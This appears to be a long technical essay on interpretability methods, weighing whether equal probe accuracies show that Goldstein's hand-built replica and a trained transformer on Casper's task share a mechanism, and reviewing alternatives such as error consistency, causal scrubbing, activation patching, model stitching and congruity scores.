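Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a much larger construction in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They wrote a programming language for manipulating symbols and compiled its programs into a type of transformer. They call the results "100% mechanistically interpretable" because they designed every neuron and connection, so no probe is needed to justify that description.

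Two changes to the replica show that probe accuracy and interpretability can vary separately. The second version scored 8.5 points higher than the first but is no easier to understand. Randomly rotating the 30-dimensional residual stream, and adjusting the weights to match, would leave the best probe score unchanged. But each coordinate would then mix y, cut-offs and filler values, so the network would be much harder to read for someone who had not seen the original design.

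Khan and colleagues measure something closer to interpretability. Their agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the idea by intervening on the network. They then compare its explanation with the known program. They ran the agent with four language models. The best model for each measure chose the right one of five roles for 79% of components, described the overall task correctly for 83% of networks, and scored 0.59 out of 1 for detailed descriptions of components. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. The share of tasks described correctly ranged from 25% to 83% across the language models, so this measure depends on the model used as well as on the network being explained.

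Goldstein's third conclusion was mainly about the original's embeddings, and it may well be correct. In his later work, he calculated how much each value of x and y contributes to the MLP neurons when attention is held at its average. He had hoped for smooth curves that clearly rose or fell, as a simple system of counting and cut-offs would produce. He found some rising and falling patterns, but the curves were less smooth than that. These curves are better evidence that the embeddings are hard to interpret than a probe score of 75.5% for a different network.

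## Do equal probe scores show that two networks work alike?

Goldstein accepted the 1.2-point difference between his original network and the second version of his replica as close enough to a match. But a network that stored a separate code for each x and ignored y would score even closer to the original. Its probe could predict the more common colour in each row of Casper's image, which is correct for 84.9% of pairs, only 0.3 points below the original's 85.2%. The network itself would answer about 15% of pairs wrongly.

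### Comparing the probes input by input

Accuracy measures how many examples a probe gets wrong, but not which ones. Suppose two probes classify the same examples into two classes, with accuracies of 85.2% and 84.0%. They give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement depends on how many mistakes they share.

| Overlap of the mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Same answer | κ |
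|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 84.0% | 14.8% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| What chance would produce | 71.6% | 2.4% | 73.9% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0% | 69.2% | −0.18 |

The two probes could therefore disagree on anywhere from about 150 to about 3,900 of Casper's 12,769 pairs. Goldstein scored each probe against its own network's answers, and the two networks' answers differ on about 1.4% of pairs, which widens the possible range of agreement between his probes to 67.8%–100%. He could have found the exact figure by comparing the two probes' predictions, without fitting anything new.

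The last column follows Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who compared image classifiers with people. Two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ that make mistakes independently agree on a share

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the inputs. Cohen's κ subtracts this from the observed agreement and divides by the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

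*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the share of responses that one classifier would have to copy from another, equally accurate one to produce the observed agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time. For accuracies of 85.2% and 84.0%, the correction for unequal accuracy is only about 3%.

A positive κ can also arise because some inputs are harder than others. Casper's image has 43 rows of a single colour and 70 rows that change colour. If two probes were perfect on the 43 rows and made mistakes independently of each other on the other 70, they would agree on 76.8% of pairs and have a κ of 0.11, only because the same rows are easy for both. Calculating κ separately for the 70 rows would give 0.

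Sampling error matters too if a researcher tests the probes on only part of the data. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. When they added confidence intervals to published comparisons of vision models with people, many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

Computing κ from the networks' own answers, without probes, doesn't work here. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of two classifiers makes no mistakes. Goldstein's replica makes no mistakes, so its κ with the original is 0 even though the two agree on 98.6% of pairs.

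Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors, which a high κ indicates, as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, always return the same sorted list but use different algorithms. In their data, 16 image networks agreed with one another beyond chance more than people agreed with one another, while agreement beyond chance between networks and people was close to zero in two of three experiments. A recurrent network designed to resemble the primate visual system made much the same errors as an ordinary feedforward network.

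Two networks can work alike even if their probes disagree. The two versions of Goldstein's replica use the same algorithm, but their probes have accuracies of 75.5% and 84.0% on the same labels, so the probes must disagree on at least 8.5% of inputs.

### The same read-out from differently organised neurons

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately changed a network's internal organisation while keeping its read-out nearly constant. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Two convolutional layers produce 800 activations, and a final layer scores each of the ten digits with a weighted sum of them.

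Half of the networks were trained normally, with 20 random seeds. The other half, also with 20 seeds, were trained with an extra loss term that favored similar responses across all images among neurons that respond most strongly to the same digit. As a result, the neurons formed groups that each specialized in one digit.

| | Ordinary | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear images | 98.6% | 98.3% |
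| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the neurons used for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Average accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

CKA, which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, did not separate the groups at all. The researchers did not fit additional probes, but the final layer is a linear classifier of the 800 activations, and its accuracy shows that a linear probe could identify the digit almost equally well in both kinds of network.

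The third row compares neurons instead of inputs. Each neuron is a point placed according to its responses, and the score measures how well the distances between points in one network match those in the other. A drop in this score is unsurprising, since the extra loss term trained the neurons to cluster. The fourth row is more informative because the networks weren't directly trained for it. It suggests that the clustered networks rely on sets of neurons that overlap less between digits.

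The evidence on robustness is weaker. The difference was statistically significant when averaged over the three heaviest levels of blur, but not at any single level. Under light blur, the clustered networks scored 0.3 points higher. The extra loss also changed how sharply neurons respond and how they connect, so the grouping alone may not explain the drop in robustness.

Someone could object that both groups of networks compute the same thing but distribute it differently over their neurons. Whether that counts as working alike depends on the claim being made. The difference in distribution would matter for a replica that assigns a particular job to each MLP neuron, as Goldstein's does. It would matter much less for a claim about the residual stream, where a rotation can change every coordinate without changing what the network does.

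CKA did fall when the researchers made the clustering term five times as strong. In a comparison of networks trained with different strengths, it went from 0.98 to 0.94, while the similarity of neuron organisation went from 0.47 to 0.28.

### Can the best score identify the source?

Even if equal scores are poor evidence that two networks work alike, the higher-scoring model might still be the right one. Avitan and Golan could check this in the simulations described earlier, because they knew which of their 20 vision models had generated each set of odd-one-out answers.

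Their "linear probe" is more flexible than a probe for a single label. It multiplies a model's activations for each of three pictures by a matrix W, uses the dot products of the results to measure how similar each pair is, and tends to choose the picture left out of the most similar pair. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, a full W has more than a million adjustable numbers. They also added randomness to make the artificial answers as inconsistent as people's.

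The results come from 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The best-scoring model was the true source in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand judgments, fewer than 50% with 100,000, and fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million. Reducing every model to its top 500 principal components, so that all had the same width, did not improve identification. Identifying the source's type of training objective was not much easier. With the set enlarged to 30 models, the best-scoring model had the same type of objective as the source in 73.7% of simulations.

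OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 was often wrongly identified as the source of data that other models had generated. To find out why, Avitan and Golan examined how far each model outscored the others on data it had generated. This lead tended to be smaller when fitting W to human judgments had changed the model's geometry a lot, and when the model had a high effective dimension after the fit. CLIP ResNet-50 had an effective dimension of 16 after the fit, compared with 137 for another model, Barlow Twins.

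This correlation across 20 models doesn't establish a cause. One possible reason for it is that a fresh fit has more to relearn from noisy answers when the source has many active directions, so even a fit of the same model reproduces its behaviour imperfectly. If so, matching the nominal widths could not solve the problem, which is consistent with the result with 500 components.

A less flexible fit identifies the source more reliably, but it predicts people's choices less well. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models on the real human judgments.

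| What the fit can adjust | CLIP ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% | 53.7% | 36.9% |
| The scale of each dimension | 55.8% | 55.6% | 39.9% |
| The full matrix W | 59.6% | 59.3% | 50.7% |

ViT-L/16 leads CLIP ResNet-50 by almost 6 points without fitting, but the two are practically tied when a full matrix is fitted. Across all 20 models, fitting shrinks the gap between the best and the worst from 16.8 points to 8.9. It improves every model by moving its geometry towards that of the human judgments, which also removes some of the differences between the models.

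The exact percentages don't carry over to Goldstein's probes, which had only 129 and 31 adjustable numbers and predicted one label. The simulations also always included the true source among the candidates, an advantage his comparison lacked. Avitan and Golan suggest testing on inputs chosen to make the candidates disagree. For Casper's task, that would mean scoring the probes on the rows that change colour, since the answer in the other rows doesn't depend on y.

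### Intermediate results that the output does not read

The probes discussed so far predict a network's final answer or a property of its inputs. Researchers also probe for the intermediate results of a hypothesised algorithm, and success there looks like much better evidence that the network follows the algorithm's steps. Darade and Thorat (2026) tested this in *Represented Is Not Computed*, using a task with an explicit formula.

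The transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must output the digit at position D when N is written in base B. To calculate this digit, divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 700, B = 8 and D = 1, 700/8 is 87.5, which rounds down to 87 and leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. Three 10-layer networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were absent from the training data.

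Linear probes recovered every step of the formula. At the D token, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and N/Bᴰ, before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96. They recovered the final answer best late in the network, at an output position, with an R² of 0.94. A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained much less, with an R² of 0.50 for N/Bᴰ. These results are consistent with a network that computes N/Bᴰ at the D token and passes it on to the output.

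Darade and Thorat tested the second half of that explanation by patching, or replacing part of a network's computation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another prompt. They replaced only what the output positions read from the position of D. If the output positions read N/Bᴰ there, a patch from a prompt with N = 100 should change the answer in the example from 7 to 4, the corresponding digit of 100 in base 8.

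| Patch from a prompt that differs only in | Keeps its own answer | Switches to the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore take only the value of D from D's position, although a probe there can read N/Bᴰ almost perfectly. Blocking their access to D's position supports this. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when they could not read it in layers 4 to 9, but dropped to 73% when they could not read it in layers 0 and 1. A search for the important connections also found that N, B and D mostly reach the output separately.

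A network can hold a number at a position even if its output doesn't use the number from there. Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a transformation that is useful at the output may produce related quantities elsewhere as a by-product. Probes also recovered the intermediate results from untrained copies of the networks to a considerable extent, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained ones, so some of this information doesn't depend on training.

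Darade and Thorat do not rule out that the network calculates N/Bᴰ. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, which could still combine N, B and D according to the formula. A replica built to calculate N/Bᴰ at the position of D and send it to the output could match the trained network's probe scores for every step of the formula, but a patch from a prompt with a different N would show that the two networks work differently.

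### Do better syntax probes mean better grammar?

One network on one task can show only that a mismatch is possible. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters to see whether probe scores generally track what models can do.

The study used three kinds of probe for sentence structure. The best known looks for a linear map of a model's activations that places words close together when they are close in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its score is the share of the tree's connections that it recovers. The study measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each containing an acceptable sentence and a slightly altered, unacceptable version. A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

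| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distances | 0.133 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Tree distances, restricted to rotation and scaling | 0.127 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Which word each word depends on | 0.000 | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The slope is the predicted change in grammatical accuracy for each unit of probe score, and none of the three slopes differs significantly from zero. Agarwal and colleagues then examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately. The two tree-distance probes predicted performance on only one, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. They treat even this result with caution, because a control probe for word meaning, trained to ignore syntax, predicted performance on irregular word forms.

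They also checked individual sentences to see whether the probe found the connection that seems essential, such as the one between a verb and the subject it must agree with. For most models, on three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict grammatical performance at all, but their data do not support so strong a claim. The result for the first probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not 32 independent cases. The study does rule out a relationship strong enough to infer one model's grammatical ability from its probe score. Its comparison of individual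 sentences does not depend on the number of models.

### What later layers could read

A defender of probes can accept all of these results, because a probe score does not directly measure a network's mechanism. A later layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, and a neuron in that layer could in principle have the same weights as the probe. A linear probe's accuracy therefore shows how accurately one such sum can predict the probed property. This holds even if no neuron computes that sum, or if two networks with the same score have different circuits.

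The researchers who found the mismatches largely share this view. Darade and Thorat do not want to abandon probing, since they used probes to form the hypothesis they then tested. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* likewise aims to limit what researchers infer from measures such as CKA, not to discredit the measures.

Networks sometimes use the information a probe finds. Researchers edited the activations of a transformer trained on Othello moves along the directions of linear probes for the board state, and the network then made moves that were legal on the edited board. For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information. A monitor that flags certain inputs, for example, only has to read the label reliably.

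However, this defence supports only a modest claim, which in Goldstein's case is that a single weighted sum could recover each network's answer about equally well (85.2% and 84.0%). Neither network relies on a single sum, since each has an MLP after the point being probed.

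## Which tests would show that the replica shares the original's mechanism?

To find out how each network combines x and y, a researcher has to change something inside it and see which answers change. The networks don't need to have the same width for these tests, because both give a 0 or a 1 for each of the same 12,769 pairs.

Fixing the attention weights at their averages already separates the two networks. It changed about 7% of the original's answers but should change almost none of the replica's, whose attention hardly varies. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Goldstein found that two of the original's eight heads account for most of the effect. When he let those two vary and fixed the other six, 98.9% of the answers stayed the same. He thinks these heads bring a noisy version of y to the third position. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suspect that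 the variation is noise that the network has learned to correct for. Under either explanation, the replica lacks something that affects about 900 of the original's answers.

### Causal scrubbing

If a hypothesis implies that part of the activations doesn't matter for a given input, replacing that part with its value from another input should not change the network's answer. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that a hypothesis permits and counts how many answers stay the same.

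According to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's hypothesis, the original answers 1 when the activations pass one threshold along α and another along β. They converted the 128 post-attention numbers into principal-component coordinates and made three kinds of replacement:

1. Replace everything outside the first two components with values from a random input.
2. Replace the value along α with one from a random input on the same side of the α threshold, and do the same for β.
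3. If an input fails the β threshold, replace its α value with any other, because the AND is 0 in any case. Do the same with α and β exchanged.

| Replacements | Full network | Attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, but keeping three components | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Step 1 | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 94.1% | 88.8% |

These scores appear to be the share of answers that match the undisturbed full network's, as defined in Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's summary, rather than the share of correct answers, as described in their captions. The captions give 98.6% as the expected maximum for the full network. If the scores measured correct answers, the 99.3% would mean that inserting values from random inputs had halved the network's mistakes. The second column also supports the summary's definition. Its stated maximum is 92.9%, which is how often the fixed-attention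 network agrees with the full one, while the fixed-attention network's share of correct answers is 92.7%. The full network's true maximum is therefore almost certainly 100%, and scrubbing lowered its score by 5.9 points instead of the roughly 4 that they reported.

That is still a good result, because replacing all the activations with those of a random input would make the network give that input's answer, which would match the original answer about 51% of the time. In the table, dropping the third component lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and treating α and β as yes-or-no values lowers it by another 3. Step 3, which relies on the AND most directly, does not lower the full network's accuracy any further.

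The replica would almost certainly fail the same test. Each of its neurons that compares y with a cut-off reads that cut-off from a separate coordinate, so keeping only two or three directions would mix one row's cut-offs with another's. In the original, three numbers supply nearly all the information the later layers use. This contrast is stronger evidence of a difference in mechanism than the probe scores are, because it concerns what the later layers use.

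Goldstein argues that if his mechanism is right and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's earlier solution is wrong, causal scrubbing has failed as a check. However, his broader account of the original and their solution could both be right. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn scrubbed only the step from the post-attention residual stream to the answer, and their hypothesis doesn't explain why a particular x has a particular value along α. The network could assign those values according to each row's colours and cut-offs, as Goldstein believes, and then combine them with y in two or three sums.

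### Scrubbing Goldstein's hypothesis

Goldstein's hypothesis permits different replacements. Row 40 changes from black to white between y = 64 and y = 65, so every y from 65 to 112 should be interchangeable in that row. All 32 black rows should also be interchangeable, whatever the value of y.

With attention fixed, however, these replacements would test almost nothing, because the activations are a constant plus u(x) plus v(y). For the pair (40, 80), replacing all of v(80) with v(20) gives exactly the activations for (40, 20), so the network gives its normal answer for (40, 20). Any hypothesis that correctly predicts the network's answers would pass, including the hypothesis that the network is a lookup table.

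To test the mechanism, the hypothesis has to say where in the activations the network keeps its count of y. A researcher could find the direction along which the activations track y best and replace only the component along that direction:

1. Run the network on (40, 80), where the correct answer is white.
2. Replace the component along the count direction with its value from (40, 20), leaving everything else as it was. The answer should turn black.
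3. Repeat with the value from (40, 70), which is on the same side of the cut-off. The answer should stay white.
4. Repeat both replacements along random directions.

Step 3 would be useless on its own, because a direction with no effect on the output would always pass it. In the first version of the replica, only one coordinate encodes y, so both predictions hold by construction. They may often fail in the original, because Goldstein's read-out recovered the exact y only 78% of the time.

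Removing random directions is an important control because almost any large disturbance can change some answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) includes this control in a study of how a language model matches brackets. Removing the directions that seemed to track the open brackets reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

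The replacements should also stay within the range of values that the network normally produces. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added random vectors to the original's post-attention activations and checked whether their two thresholds still predicted the original's answers. The predictions held for small vectors but quickly broke down for large ones. They consider this breakdown reasonable because the MLP only approximates an AND gate and had never received such inputs. A failed replacement would therefore be ambiguous if it pushed the activations far outside their usual range.

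### Stitching the two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use the other's activations. For Casper's task, a researcher would freeze both networks and add a linear map, with biases, from the replica's 30 post-attention activations to 128 numbers. The original's MLP and unembedding would then produce an answer from those 128 numbers. The researcher would train the map's 3,968 parameters to make the final answers correct. A second map, with 3,870 parameters, would connect the original's activations to the replica's later layers.

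Almudévar and Ortega, in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, divide the stitched network's accuracy by the normal accuracy of the network that supplies the later layers. They compute this ratio for stitching in each direction and use the lower one as the score.

Stitching in only one direction can be misleading. Suppose a third network has already computed the correct answer by this point and stores it as one number, 0 or 1. A linear map can send 0 to an activation for which the original outputs 0, and 1 to an activation for which it outputs 1. The stitched network would then always be right, even though the original has no single number like that after attention. In the reverse direction, the map is a linear probe, because it has to compute the answer as one weighted sum of the original's activations. Goldstein's linear probe reached 85.2%.

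Almudévar and Ortega prove that, if the later layers make the best possible use of their normal input, a perfect stitch in one direction means only that the source has all the label information that the target has. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. Stitching in the two directions often gave similar results, but for many pairs the results differed widely. They didn't test transformers or stitch networks of different architectural types.

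The two directions would test different parts of Goldstein's account. When the replica supplies the activations, the map can only move the original's 128 numbers along a straight line as y increases. Success would suggest that the original's MLP can work with an exact count. When the original supplies them, the map has to extract that count and the cut-offs for each row.

#### When the map does the work

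Success in both directions wouldn't prove that the mechanisms match, even with linear maps. For example, a lookup network with no counting or cut-offs could store x and y as one-hot codes of 113 numbers each. Its later layers would find the largest number in each code and look up the answer for that pair in a table.

A linear map from the lookup network to the replica can contain the replica's embedding table. For each x it outputs the 26 numbers that Goldstein chose, and for each y it outputs y itself. The replica's MLP then computes the correct output for every pair.

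The reverse map also exists. For y, it can output the 113 scores 2jy − j², the largest of which is at j = y. For x, let c be the list of 26 numbers that the replica stores for the current row and cᵢ the list for row i. The map outputs

2cᵢ·c − |cᵢ|²

for each i. This is largest where cᵢ equals c. Several rows may tie, but rows with the same 26 numbers have the same colours, so the table gives the right answer whichever of them it uses. The lookup network and the replica therefore get a perfect stitching score in both directions.

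Restricting the map to rotations and a change of scale would make the test harder to pass. Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing a more flexible set of maps never lowers the similarity of two representations, measured by how well each can reconstruct the other. But the restricted test would also reject some networks that share an algorithm, such as the two versions of Goldstein's replica.

Holding out whole rows is a better safeguard. A map fitted from the lookup network on 90 rows contains no information about the other 23, because each of those rows has its own coordinate that was always zero during fitting. A network that encodes cut-offs consistently could still pass on the held-out rows. A failure would be less informative than a pass, because 90 rows may be too few to fit a map from 128 dimensions.

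The scores also need a baseline. A stitched network that ignored y and gave each row its more common colour would be right for 84.9% of pairs, which gives a ratio of 0.86 with the original's later layers and 0.85 with the replica's. A more detailed target would make the test stricter. When Almudévar and Ortega merged 100 image classes into 20 broader ones, the stitching scores were almost always at least as high with the 20 classes as with the 100. Casper's task has only two classes, so it would be worth checking whether the stitched network reproduces the size of the difference between the scores for 0 and 1, as well as which score is higher.

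### Putting hand-set parts into the trained network

Another test is to replace one part of the trained network with the corresponding hand-set part of the replica. If the network still works, the hypothesis accounts for at least what the rest of the network uses from that part.

The best-known parts with hand-set weights are copies of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the detectors' algorithm from the trained weights, then built a network from scratch to carry it out. They showed both sets of neurons synthetic curves, and the artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. The networks don't need the same width for this comparison, since each neuron gives one number per image. But similar responses to synthetic curves don't guarantee that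 the artificial neurons could replace the natural ones on photographs, and the artificial neurons were less robust to colours and textures.

More recently, researchers have replaced parts of language models as they run. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes short programs that imitate the attention patterns of individual heads. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads with their closest programs left performance on question-answering tasks intact. The more a program's pattern overlapped with the head's, the less the replacement harmed the model's text prediction.

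A replacement can also seem to succeed because the rest of the network makes it unnecessary. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced two attention heads with programs in a circuit that handles quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, then trained the whole model further until it behaved exactly as required. After that training, removing both programs did not change the model's decisions, so the programs were no longer responsible for the behaviour. A substitution test should therefore keep the other weights frozen and compare the result with that of deleting the part.

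For Casper's task, the easiest part to replace is a single MLP neuron, because its activation is one number whatever the width of the residual stream. Four neurons together reproduce 98.7% of the original's answers. One of them, neuron 877, pushes the answer towards black from the right and seems to follow the boundary x + y = 133 in step 4 of the secret rule. Row 92, for example, is white up to y = 40 and black from y = 41, so a hand-set neuron for this row would compute max(0, y − 40.5).

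A researcher could replace neuron 877 with such a neuron, using one scale factor for all rows, and compare how far the score falls from 98.7% with how far it falls when neuron 877 is set to zero. Goldstein noticed that neuron 877's active region extends slightly past the correct boundary, so the other three neurons may have adapted to that error and work less well with an exact replacement.

A similar test can check whether the network counts along y. It keeps attention fixed and replaces the 113 learned lists v(y) with points on a straight line, a + by, where a and b are lists of 128 numbers. The fixed-attention network normally gets 92.7% of pairs right, and it could get at most 84.9% if every v(y) were the same. If the score stayed near 92.7% with the straight line, that would be good evidence for counting. The score might rise if the original's mistakes come from counting imperfectly,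 unless the numbers for x have adapted to the irregular count.

Substituting a part tests only whether the replacement can do the same job, and the test becomes weaker as the part gets larger. Replacing the entire original with the replica would raise accuracy from 98.6% to 100%, but this would not show that they work the same way. Goldstein himself points out that a hand-set part could be useful even if its mechanism were somewhat different. He also worries that a trained part might have several functions and that the replacement reproduces only one.

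### Comparing many implementations

Networks with the same algorithm can have quite different activations, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares whole sets of networks instead of one pair. It treats two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it.

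Their procedure starts by making variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm. It then repeats two comparisons many times:

1. Is a variant of the first network closer to another variant of the first network than to a variant of the second?
2. Is a variant of the second network closer to another variant of the second network than to a variant of the first?

Distance here means the error left after linear maps have predicted each network's activations from the other's, so the widths can differ. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions, the congruity score is

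1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, both shares are about 50% and congruity is 1. If every variant is closer to its own set, both shares are 100% and congruity is 0. Shares of 90% and 80% give a congruity of 0.3.

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they knew. They hand-coded six transformers, each using a different algorithm to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They used the method behind *InterpBench* to make 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

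Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The networks all did the same task well, so comparing their accuracy could not have revealed these differences.

Sun and Toneva also tested pretrained language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

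Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In another experiment, GPT-2 predicting ordinary next words had a congruity of 0.48 with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech. This is slightly higher than the 0.43 between sorting algorithms, although the two GPT-2 tasks are clearly different.

The formula can also give a high score even when the two networks' variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose one network's variants are nearly identical and the other's are spread over a sphere around them. In a space with many dimensions, two random points on a sphere are usually farther from each other than from its centre. So p₁ is 1, p₂ is close to 0, and congruity is close to 1. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal the problem.

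#### What the theorems assume

Sun and Toneva prove bounds in both directions between the similarity of activations and the equivalence of algorithms. Let ε be a bound on how far any implementation of one algorithm can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Then

ε ≥ (D − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

where D is the distance between the two networks' activations and Δ bounds the difference between their outputs. L limits how strongly a small change in a network's circuit can affect its activations. If D is 1, L is 3 and the three subtracted terms add up to 0.2, the algorithms differ by at least 0.2.

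The upper bound is the sum of D, these error terms, and the spread of each algorithm's implementations. If an algorithm's implementations differ widely, as the replica's do, even a distance of zero between two networks guarantees little.

The terms δ₁ and δ₂ are a bigger problem for Casper's task. They measure the error when a linear map converts each layer's activations into the network's output, and the output back into the activations. Linear probes do poorly after attention in both of Goldstein's networks, so the δ terms are large there and neither bound is very informative about this layer. The procedure might still work, but showing that it does would require calibration experiments.

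#### Congruity between the original and the replica

A researcher could fairly easily make variants of the replica by changing the filler values, re-encoding the cut-offs or training new networks with the same internal structure. Making variants of the original is harder because nobody knows its algorithm for certain. For the language models, Sun and Toneva made variants by altering components outside the known circuit. In the original, this could mean altering some of the 1,020 MLP neurons that Goldstein left out of his sum. But the variants would keep the original's embeddings, and their post-attention activations would be identical if only the MLP changed. The variants would therefore always be closer to one another than to the replica, even if the replica had the right algorithm.

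Retraining the original from different random seeds would produce more varied networks, although they might not all learn the same algorithm. The linear maps would also need testing on held-out rows. A fair test would include alternatives to the replica, such as the lookup network and a network built to interpolate between training examples. If the original were no more congruent with the replica than with the lookup network, the test would give no reason to prefer Goldstein's algorithm.
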